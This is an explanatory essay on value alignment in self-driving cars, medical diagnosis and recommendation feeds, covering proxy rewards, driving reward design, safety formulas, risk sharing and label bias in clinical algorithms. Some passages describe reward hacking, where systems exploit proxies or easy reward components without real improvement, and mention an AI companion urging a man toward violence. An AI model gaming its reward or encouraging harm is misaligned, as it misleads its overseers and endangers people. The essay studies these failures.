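# Value alignment in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and content recommendation: what differs and what should transfer

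## What does it mean to align a driving, diagnostic or recommendation system?

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values, so that what a system does matches what the people it affects want or are due. Much of the writing on the subject concerns hypothetical, very powerful machines. For example, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that about a quarter of the 172 papers they reviewed cite Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence.

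The same problem comes up with software already in daily use. A driving system performs the whole task of driving a car, with or without a person on standby. A diagnostic system estimates from patient data whether a disease is present or likely. A recommendation system selects and orders the posts, videos or other items a person sees. People want quite different things from these systems, which can also fail them in different ways.

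### The aim and the stand-in

People do not express what they want from a car, a cancer test or a news feed as a formula. McKinlay and colleagues mention the self-driving vehicle that ought to drive "safely and smoothly". Any passenger understands that request, but a computer cannot execute it as it stands. Developers therefore choose a quantity they can measure, as a proxy for the true aim, and train or tune the system on it.

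*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which deals mainly with language models, defines the gap formally. The true quality of an output y in situation x is r\*(x, y), which nobody observes directly. Developers instead use a proxy score, r̃(x, y), built from human ratings or automatic checks. The proxy is faulty whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from r\*, so its absolute values can be wrong as long as better outputs score higher. Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with real quality, but continued optimisation tends to push the system towards unusual outputs that score well without being good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

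Even a very small fault in the proxy reward may be enough to misalign a system. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a toy example with three states: an ordinary state, a useful stepping stone and the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a very long time back in the ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward, M/20, for being on the stepping stone, the policy with the best average proxy reward stays there forever and never tries for the goal. The example is artificial and doesn't show how many real systems resemble it. But engagement (the clicks, watch time and replies that recommenders predict) is somewhat like the stepping stone, since a person has to look at a post before it can do them any good.

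In driving, the obvious proxy is the crash record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports well over 100 million driverless miles and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published this after a few deadly incidents involving pets. Those incidents prompted the company to look for another way to build trust, according to Jones (2025) in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. The pet deaths don't weaken the crash figures, but the figures cover only crashes that seriously injure people, so they leave out a harm that the public evidently cared about.

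Breast screening is a subtler example. It aims to reduce deaths from breast cancer without causing too many false alarms, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* links to anxiety and unnecessary, invasive procedures. Measuring the effect on deaths takes years, so studies often report how many cancers screening finds. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, reading mammograms with AI support found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0). The increase could mean lives saved or overdiagnosis, which is finding tumours that would never have troubled the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Cancers that surfaced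 between screening rounds also fell by 12%, although that difference was not statistically significant.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar rise with AI in the Danish programme, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers detected per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Both changes are in the desired direction, but neither measures overdiagnosis, because a harmless cancer still counts as a true positive.

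For recommenders, the usual proxy is engagement. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes that video services optimise for long viewing because it brings in advertising revenue. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that a recommender may predict and maximise engagement perfectly and still do harm. More data about clicks will not fix that harm, because it does not come from prediction error. Diagnostic software that gets better at predicting which women have dangerous tumours moves closer to the purpose of screening, whereas a recommender that gets better at predicting clicks may move further from what its users would choose on reflection.

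### From data to decision

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One part of its model combines their data into a picture of the objects around the car. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, this part can supply the signal to turn round or take another route. The system then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, which a separate validation layer checks on board. Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in similar terms, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The proxy is applied during training, when the driving software receives rewards and penalties for its actions in a simulator.

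A diagnostic system typically turns an image or a patient record into a probability, then flags the case if the probability exceeds a chosen level, the decision threshold. Some mammography products give a risk score instead of a probability. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two studies that used these scores differently. In the MASAI study, one radiologist read the images with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read every case without seeing the software's result, and any score above a preset level sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it out.

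In a diagnostic system, the proxy is the training label. The best evidence of whether a patient had cancer would come from long follow-up, tissue and molecular tests, and clinical outcomes. That is expensive, so developers often settle for "ground truth", which *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* describes as a surrogate that may rest on expert opinion or a majority vote. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin samples and agreed completely on 424 of them, just over half. Software trained on such labels learns to reproduce expert opinion, even for cases on which experts disagree.

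Recommenders start from a much larger pile. The social network X released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. As X (2026) explains in the notes to that code, the software first gathers candidates, both recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts from elsewhere on the network that fit the person's history. Filters take out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model then estimates the probability of fifteen reactions to each remaining post, from a like or a reply to muting the author or reporting the post, and the program adds them up:

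score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After an adjustment that stops one author from filling the feed, the system selects the posts with the highest scores.

Suppose this sum gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.25. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply scores 0.55 and ranks higher, whether the replies are grateful or furious. The negative weights add displeasure to the proxy, but only if someone expresses it by pressing a button, so the proxy doesn't capture a reader's later regret about an evening spent on the platform.

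### Whose goals count

This leaves open whose wishes the system should match. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it), from social alignment, where its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them.

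In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he carries on regardless, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but better engineering can help only if Mark wants to fix the problem. If he is indifferent, he has to be held to outside rules or norms.

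Social alignment requires operators to strike the balance society would choose, which may leave some externalities in place. Society cannot supply a complete ranking of all options, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed for any non-dictatorial way of combining individual preferences. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that systems respect the rankings on which people broadly agree. This helps most with driving, where nearly everyone agrees that the car should not hit people, and much less with choosing the mix of news and entertainment in a feed.

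The roles are easy to assign for a driverless taxi. The operator is the company that runs the fleet, the user is the passenger, and the third parties are everybody else on or near the road. They are harder to assign in diagnosis, where one firm builds the software, a hospital or screening programme runs it, a radiologist uses it, and the patient whose health is at stake may never see it. The third parties include other patients who need the same radiologists. With a recommender, the platform is the operator and the person scrolling is the user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also counts content producers and non-users as stakeholders. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) sets the goals of users, designers and society as a whole as the target for recommendations, which describes the problem fairly but doesn't help resolve conflicts between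 those goals.

### What context changes

People can act on a value such as safety or privacy only after someone has interpreted it for a particular setting and tied it to things a system can detect. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues call this step contextualisation and consider it critical to alignment but still vague as a process. Settings are too varied for developers to program them all in advance, and they can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a relative. Alignment therefore needs repeated checking. How much misalignment people can tolerate depends on the case. A picture generator whose style some users dislike is a nuisance, while a sentencing tool that is harsher on one group is unacceptable. The review found no single ethical theory that suits every system, though whether one framework could cover them all remains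 in dispute. Its search stopped in November 2023 and one person did all the coding, so it is one careful reader's account of the field before language models became dominant.

The vagueness persists in later work. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) sorts 281 language-technology papers by what systems should align to, and the most common label is "underspecified". The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) at least gives concrete cases. Respecting a patient's autonomy means giving the individual full information in some cultures and deciding as a family in others, and safe driving has to account for local speed limits and pedestrian habits.

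For driving, diagnosis and recommendation, a good deal of "context" comes down to six questions.

| | Driving system | Diagnostic system | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Passengers and anyone on or near the road | Mainly the patient | Users, creators, non-users, public debate |
| How fast do decisions fall? | In milliseconds | Usually slowly enough for a clinician to review them | Whenever a feed loads, with no human review |
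| Does the right answer come to light? | A crash shows at once, a lucky escape may not | Often only after long follow-up, sometimes never | A click shows at once, lasting benefit seldom does |
| Can people undo an error? | Rarely, after a collision | In part: a further test can clear a false alarm, but lost time stays lost | Easily for one item, hardly for a slow change in habits or views |
| Did those affected consent? | Passengers did, bystanders did not | Usually to the examination, not always to the software | Users did on paper, non-users did not |
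| Does the system change what people want? | Hardly | Little | It can |

Delayed diagnosis matters more than the table shows. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a mammography model gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. Testing the software only against what radiologists had already found would have made it look nearly faultless.

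The last row shows how recommenders differ from the other two systems. McKinlay and colleagues describe a social media user who at first wants entertainment but later wants to scroll less, so the feed no longer suits them. The problem is harder if the feed itself caused the change, because satisfying a wish that the system produced is poor evidence of alignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that long exposure to recommended content can shift people's goals without their noticing. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's most vivid case, a young man who went to kill the Queen of the United Kingdom with a crossbow, involves an AI companion that urged him on, not a recommender.

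A single recommendation carries very little risk, since a dull or nasty video wastes only a minute before the user swipes to the next. The greater risk comes from repetition, because each reaction informs the predictions used to choose the next item, and from scale, because one set of weights orders the feeds of everybody on the platform. A change to those weights that left one user in 10,000 clearly worse off would harm 10,000 people on a platform with 100 million users, yet nobody could spot it in a single feed. The size of such effects is unsettled. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on adolescent well-being and polarisation mixed, and stress how hard it is to separate the recommender's influence from what users do anyway. A fault in a driving or diagnostic system also repeats across a whole fleet or screening programme, but each repetition is a crash or a missed tumour that somebody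 can, at least in principle, find and investigate, whereas a recommender's harm may involve no single incident to report.

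## What should a self-driving car aim at, and who bears the remaining risk?

Passengers want a car that drives safely and comfortably and gets them there on time, while the people outside it mostly want it not to hit them. To give the car these goals, developers can write a reward by hand, have the car imitate human drivers, rank a list of rules by priority, or set a minimum distance that the car must keep. Many systems combine several of these methods. None removes all danger, because a car that accepted no risk could never drive. The choice of aim therefore also determines how passengers, cyclists and everyone else share the residual risk, which is what remains after all safety measures.

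### Hand-written rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software through rewards and penalties, usually in a simulator. The designer must put a number on everything that matters in a drive, such as progress, collisions, traffic law and comfort. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for such rewards and applies them to 19 published papers, whose rewards did poorly.

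One way to check a reward function is to compare how it scores two trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking place. Anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores scored the crash higher.

Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and takes off 20 for a collision. On a 10 km trip, crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, and staying parked earns nothing. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers the crash's score to −10, which correctly ranks it below staying parked, but the penalty is still far too small. Another of the checks is to find the success rate, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same. A completed trip earns 100 points, so 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, and p is 1/11. Driving would therefore score better than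 staying parked even if nearly ten trips in eleven ended in a crash. To keep the car parked until it can average a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about ten million points.

Under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by real-world standards. Small penalties also have a practical use, because a car that loses too many points for crashing early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

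The rewards in 13 of the 19 papers also gave points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes can also discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. These were research projects from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the cars now on the road, but specialists wrote the rewards.

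### Imitating human drivers

Imitation lets developers train a driving model without writing down what good driving is. They record human drivers and train the model to predict the path the human took. Most end-to-end models, in which a single network turns camera images and other inputs into a planned path, are first trained this way, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

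The drawback is that the model copies human drivers' faults, just as diagnostic software that learns from pathologists' opinions copies theirs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of stop signs, where many people roll slowly through although the law requires a full stop. Their more serious objection is that one model can have a better average loss than another and still be much more dangerous. On a wide road a human may keep a little to the left or to the right, and either is fine, but the model's loss still rises whenever it misjudges how likely each path was. Since nearly all driving is of this kind, small gains here can outweigh a terrible response to a rare hazard in the average.

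Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. A common measure of loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what the human did. Suppose that hazards make up 0.03% of scenes and that the human always steers round them. Model B gives this a probability of 99%, and model A only 50%, so A would drive into half of the obstacles. A's loss is about 0.68 higher in each hazard, but averaged over all scenes the difference is only 0.0002. If A's loss is just 0.01 lower in each ordinary scene, that advantage is about fifty times as large, and A has the lower average loss overall.

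The 0.03% figure is realistic. It comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo project that searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenes, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. Trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured how close various models came to the well-rated paths. This score correlated only mildly with how closely a model matched the logged path. One model, WayNet, was among the best at matching the logged path but did much worse than most others on the rater-based score, while another, HMVLM, showed the opposite pattern. This supports Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, although the models only planned paths for recorded scenes and did not drive.

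The raters' score is itself a fairly lenient proxy. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. It needs 6 points to count as safe and feasible. Under these rules as written, a path whose only fault is a near-miss keeps 8 points, though raters may deduct more when several faults coincide.

### Correcting the imitation

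Researchers now often add a second stage of training, which Yang and colleagues call post-training. One example is the method of Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, which targets paths that look human but are unsafe. When a human brakes behind a stopped car, a path that ends two metres further on may mean a collision, while one that ends two metres short is harmless. Ordinary imitation penalises both equally. Shang and colleagues therefore also run each candidate path through a simulator, which scores it like this:

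score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The method then pairs a preferred path with a rejected one. The preferred path has the best combination of human likeness and simulator score, while the rejected path can be close to the human's but have a low simulator score. Training makes the preferred path more probable relative to the rejected one. The resulting model scored 90.0 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark, 1.9 points more than the best model trained on imitation alone. The human drivers scored 94.8.

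Because this formula multiplies its scores, a path that scores zero for collisions gets zero overall, however quick and comfortable it is. The X feed adds up its predictions, so enough expected replies can make up for some expected reports. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prevent a similar trade-off in driving by giving each requirement its own pass mark, so smoother routine driving cannot compensate for failing at hazards. But a strict formula can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that the multiplied formula heavily penalises leaving the road, which may be what a car should do to avoid an emergency.

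Three papers from 2026 modify this method. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* drops the pairs so that every candidate path can contribute to training. *DriveReward* adds learned scores for legality and for following route commands to the simulator formula. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models*, a checker gives each action +1 for every traffic rule it satisfies and −1 for every rule it breaks, ignores rules that don't apply, and takes the average. The reward also includes a small bonus for compliance and a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. Averaging allows trade-offs that the simulator formula rules out. An action that satisfies four rules and breaks one scores 0.6 before the bonus, whichever rule it breaks.

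Yang and colleagues report that designers still usually tune the weights of combined rewards by hand, and that the total reward can rise because the model exploits an easy component, even though the driving as a whole gets no better. Knox and colleagues had found much the same five years earlier. Most of the evidence also comes from benchmarks, where the leading scores are now too close to distinguish real progress from chance. The few tests with real vehicles used different cars, sensors and scenarios, so their results are hard to compare.

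### Ranking the rules

Weights allow trades that most people would refuse, such as a slightly higher chance of a collision for a quicker trip. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked rules by priority instead. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules, some of which rank above others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less.

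Suppose a car can't stop in time for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. The rules also measure degrees of violation, because the car may have to break one. A speed rule can measure how long the car stays above the limit. A rule about harm can measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible. Some rules may have no fixed order, so that developers or local law can decide which takes priority. Censi and colleagues write that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion would set the priorities.

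The order can have awkward results. In another of their examples, the only way round the obstacle leads into an oncoming car. The rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That is reasonable here, but read strictly, the same order ranks a light scrape that is the car's fault as worse than a severe crash that someone else causes. This suits the operator, who is liable for the scrape, better than the people in the crash. If avoiding collisions always comes first, any reduction in the chance of one, however tiny, also justifies any delay, and the car would hardly ever overtake.

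Other priorities change from one trip to the next. A driving system's operational design domain is the roads, weather and speeds it is designed to handle. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (Rakow et al., AIhub, 2025) proposes "value-aligned" domains that also specify which values take priority there and when the car should hand a decision to the passenger or fleet manager. For example, punctuality may matter more than saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but less on a leisure trip. Asking the passenger is sensible for choices like these, but it would not work in the article's opening example, in which a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to respond.

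### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets limits that a car must stay within whatever its other goals, rather than ranking outcomes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presents it as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car on a busy motorway can't rule out every crash, because other vehicles can drive into it, but it can avoid causing one. The model has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

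For the first rule, the minimum distance to the car in front is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect, b_max. The rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, and then brakes at no less than b_min. The first two terms give the distance it covers before responding, and the third its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers before it stops.

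For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

The proof goes step by step through time. The rear car starts off only when the distance is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, the car may accelerate by no more than a during its response time and must then brake by at least b_min. By the definition of d, it has just enough room to brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, formally models this situation and two cars driving towards each other, with a safety theorem for each.

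The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max. Setting b_max very high makes this assumption safer, but it also means treating every car in front as if it could stop instantly. In the example, the distance would grow to 54 metres, and traffic would hardly flow with gaps that large. Choosing b_max therefore involves a judgement about how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of mobility, even though it looks like a physical constant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because regulators have a mandate to make that judgement.

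### Dividing the risk

A car can respect all these limits and still have several paths to choose from. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist. Passing close endangers the cyclist, while swinging out wide takes the car nearer to oncoming traffic and endangers the passenger. In made-up units of risk, the choice might look like this:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
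| Path A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Path B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that protects whoever is worst off takes path B. The argument for A is that fewer people would get hurt if every car drove this way. The argument for B is that the passenger chose to get in, whereas the cyclist gains nothing from the ride and never agreed to it. Commercial pressure favours A, since passengers have a personal incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others.

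Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines these principles. At each step it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts how others will move. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a model fitted to American crash records, which uses speeds, masses and the angle and area of impact. The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. From the rest, it picks the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress.

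The penalty for risk has four parts. The first is the average risk to everyone, the second is the average difference in risk between any two people, and the third is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. The fourth reduces the weight given to risk to people who create the danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never to zero.

The figures in the table give path A an average of 4.5 and a difference of 7, and path B an average of 5 and a difference of 0. If only these two parts count, B is the better choice when the weight on equality is more than about 7% of the weight on the average. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to "a social consensus". They used equal weights in their tests.

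Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. In the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk than the selfish one did, for a small increase in risk to the car. The harm in the simulated crashes largely followed the same pattern, except that road users outside the car, taken together, suffered about as much with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attributed this exception to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. They did not test the discount for responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

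Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) later objected, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, that the planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. In their example, a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may be quite safe given the car's plan, but the other driver doesn't know that plan and may feel in real danger. They also mention critics who say that Geisslinger's ethical principles can conflict in some scenarios.

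Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios. The egoistic planner minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic one minimised risk from the other road users' perspective, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for example, the collective planner let another vehicle pass before turning, whereas the egoistic planner turned first. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in significant danger without reducing the risk to others much further.

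This is good but limited evidence that a car can consider other people without giving up much. About 80% of the scenarios were T-junctions, the other vehicles again did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the others were about its plans. The collective planner also does not settle the choice in the table. It minimises a kind of total, so it would still take path A and leave the cyclist with most of the risk.

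### Crash dilemmas and personal features

Public debate has focused on a more dramatic problem, in which a crash is certain and the car can only choose whom to hit. The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018, collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. They generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

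Censi and colleagues took these dilemmas seriously, as "something to solve in a split second", but Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that they are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. In the survey, the outcomes are certain and the victims known, whereas a real car has only uncertain forecasts. If it has time to compare potential victims, it usually has time to brake. Even the dog example is artificial, because the article assumes that swerving towards another car or into a barrier would risk only material damage, which cannot be guaranteed at speed.

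I think the critics are right about the dilemmas, but the question of who bears the risk remains. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* points out that ordinary decisions about when to brake and how much distance to keep already determine who faces more risk. (IEAI is the ethics institute in Munich that took part in Geisslinger's project.) The differences are tiny for any one manoeuvre, but they add up. If a fleet overtakes a million cyclists a day, an extra risk of one in a hundred million each time means one more collision every hundred days on average.

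The survey's preferences about which kinds of people to spare do not carry over. The German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving rejected such choices in 2017. Its rules prohibit any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The ban on distinguishing by age contradicts what most people in the survey said they wanted. If alignment includes what people are owed, a popular preference for sparing the young does not justify programming a car to put an old person at greater risk.

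Geisslinger's planner leaves out age, gender and quality of life. It does distinguish people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but this reflects how exposed they are at that moment, and a driver who gets out of the car changes groups. The same impact tends to injure an 80-year-old more severely than a 30-year-old, so by leaving out age the planner will underestimate the danger to older pedestrians. Age is a routine input in diagnosis because it helps estimate the patient's own risk, but in a crash the car could use it to decide whose safety to give up.

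## Whose values decide what a diagnostic system reports?

The developers of a diagnostic system have to decide what counts as illness, which facts about a patient to use, and how likely a disease must be before the software flags it. People who agree on all the medical facts can still disagree about these choices, which can affect who gets a kidney or an operation. The system may still look more neutral than a car that has to divide risk between a passenger and a cyclist, because it only estimates whether somebody is ill.

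### Choosing the label

The best-known example is an algorithm that predicted patients' need for care rather than a particular disease. Many large American health systems run care-management programmes, which give chronically ill people extra nursing and primary-care appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score to find candidates for these programmes. It automatically selected those in the 97th percentile or above, and doctors helped decide whether to include those from the 55th to the 96th.

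In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared these scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). At the score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8 (NIHCM's summary of the study, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*). The researchers then replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5% (Chicago Booth, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*).

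The cause was the training label, future health-care costs, which the developers used as a proxy for need. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care and less trust in it. If, hypothetically, a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic illness for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, a correct prediction of $8,000 means four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient.

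Predicting costs more accurately would not have closed this gap. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer instead tried a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. NIHCM reports that this reduced the bias by 84%, while Chicago Booth reports 86%.

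Cost was an understandable choice because many datasets include it and sicker people do tend to cost more. It is also close to what an insurer wants to know, so the fault looks smaller to an insurer than to a patient.

Developers can also take the label from patients. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in studies of white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which could be due to causes outside the knee, such as stress. To test this, one research team trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. The grade accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's prediction accounted for 43%. Much of the gap that the grade missed was therefore associated with features visible in the knee. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare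 Through Machine Learning* uses this study as its example of how an algorithm can remedy a health disparity rather than reinforce it.

A pain score is subjective, but pain is usually why patients see a doctor. The choice of label could also affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a new knee. If surgeons used the network's prediction in place of the grade, the proportion of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether the operation would help these extra patients. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on.

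### Choosing the inputs

Race is a much more contentious input than age or sex, and the main dispute has been about an equation for kidney function.

Doctors judge kidneys by their filtration rate. Measuring it directly is laborious, so they usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscle produces. From 1999, the standard equation also included race. Its developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls a misconception. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, the equation gave Black patients a 21% higher estimate, which made their kidneys appear healthier. Later versions raised the estimate by 16% or 8%.

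American doctors generally refer patients for a kidney transplant when the patients start dialysis or their estimated kidney function falls below 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. If the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race, a white patient qualifies. A Black patient with the same blood result, age and sex gets 20.9 after the 16% increase for race, and has to wait until the disease gets worse.

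In 2021, a national task force recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Only one of the six considerations it had weighed, listed in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, was how well the estimates matched measured kidney function. The others included the consequences for care and how easily laboratories could adopt each method. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that even making accuracy the main target is a value judgement.

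The American transplant network required the new equation from July 2022. From January 2023, it also made transplant centres request waiting-time credit for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. At one large Chicago centre, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 candidates gained an average of 2.7 years, while 104 gained nothing because the centre had no suitable old test results. Nationally, 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others.

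Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects to the new equation. He argues that the old one led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. He adds that the new one is projected to remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. Some of them may then get treatment too late.

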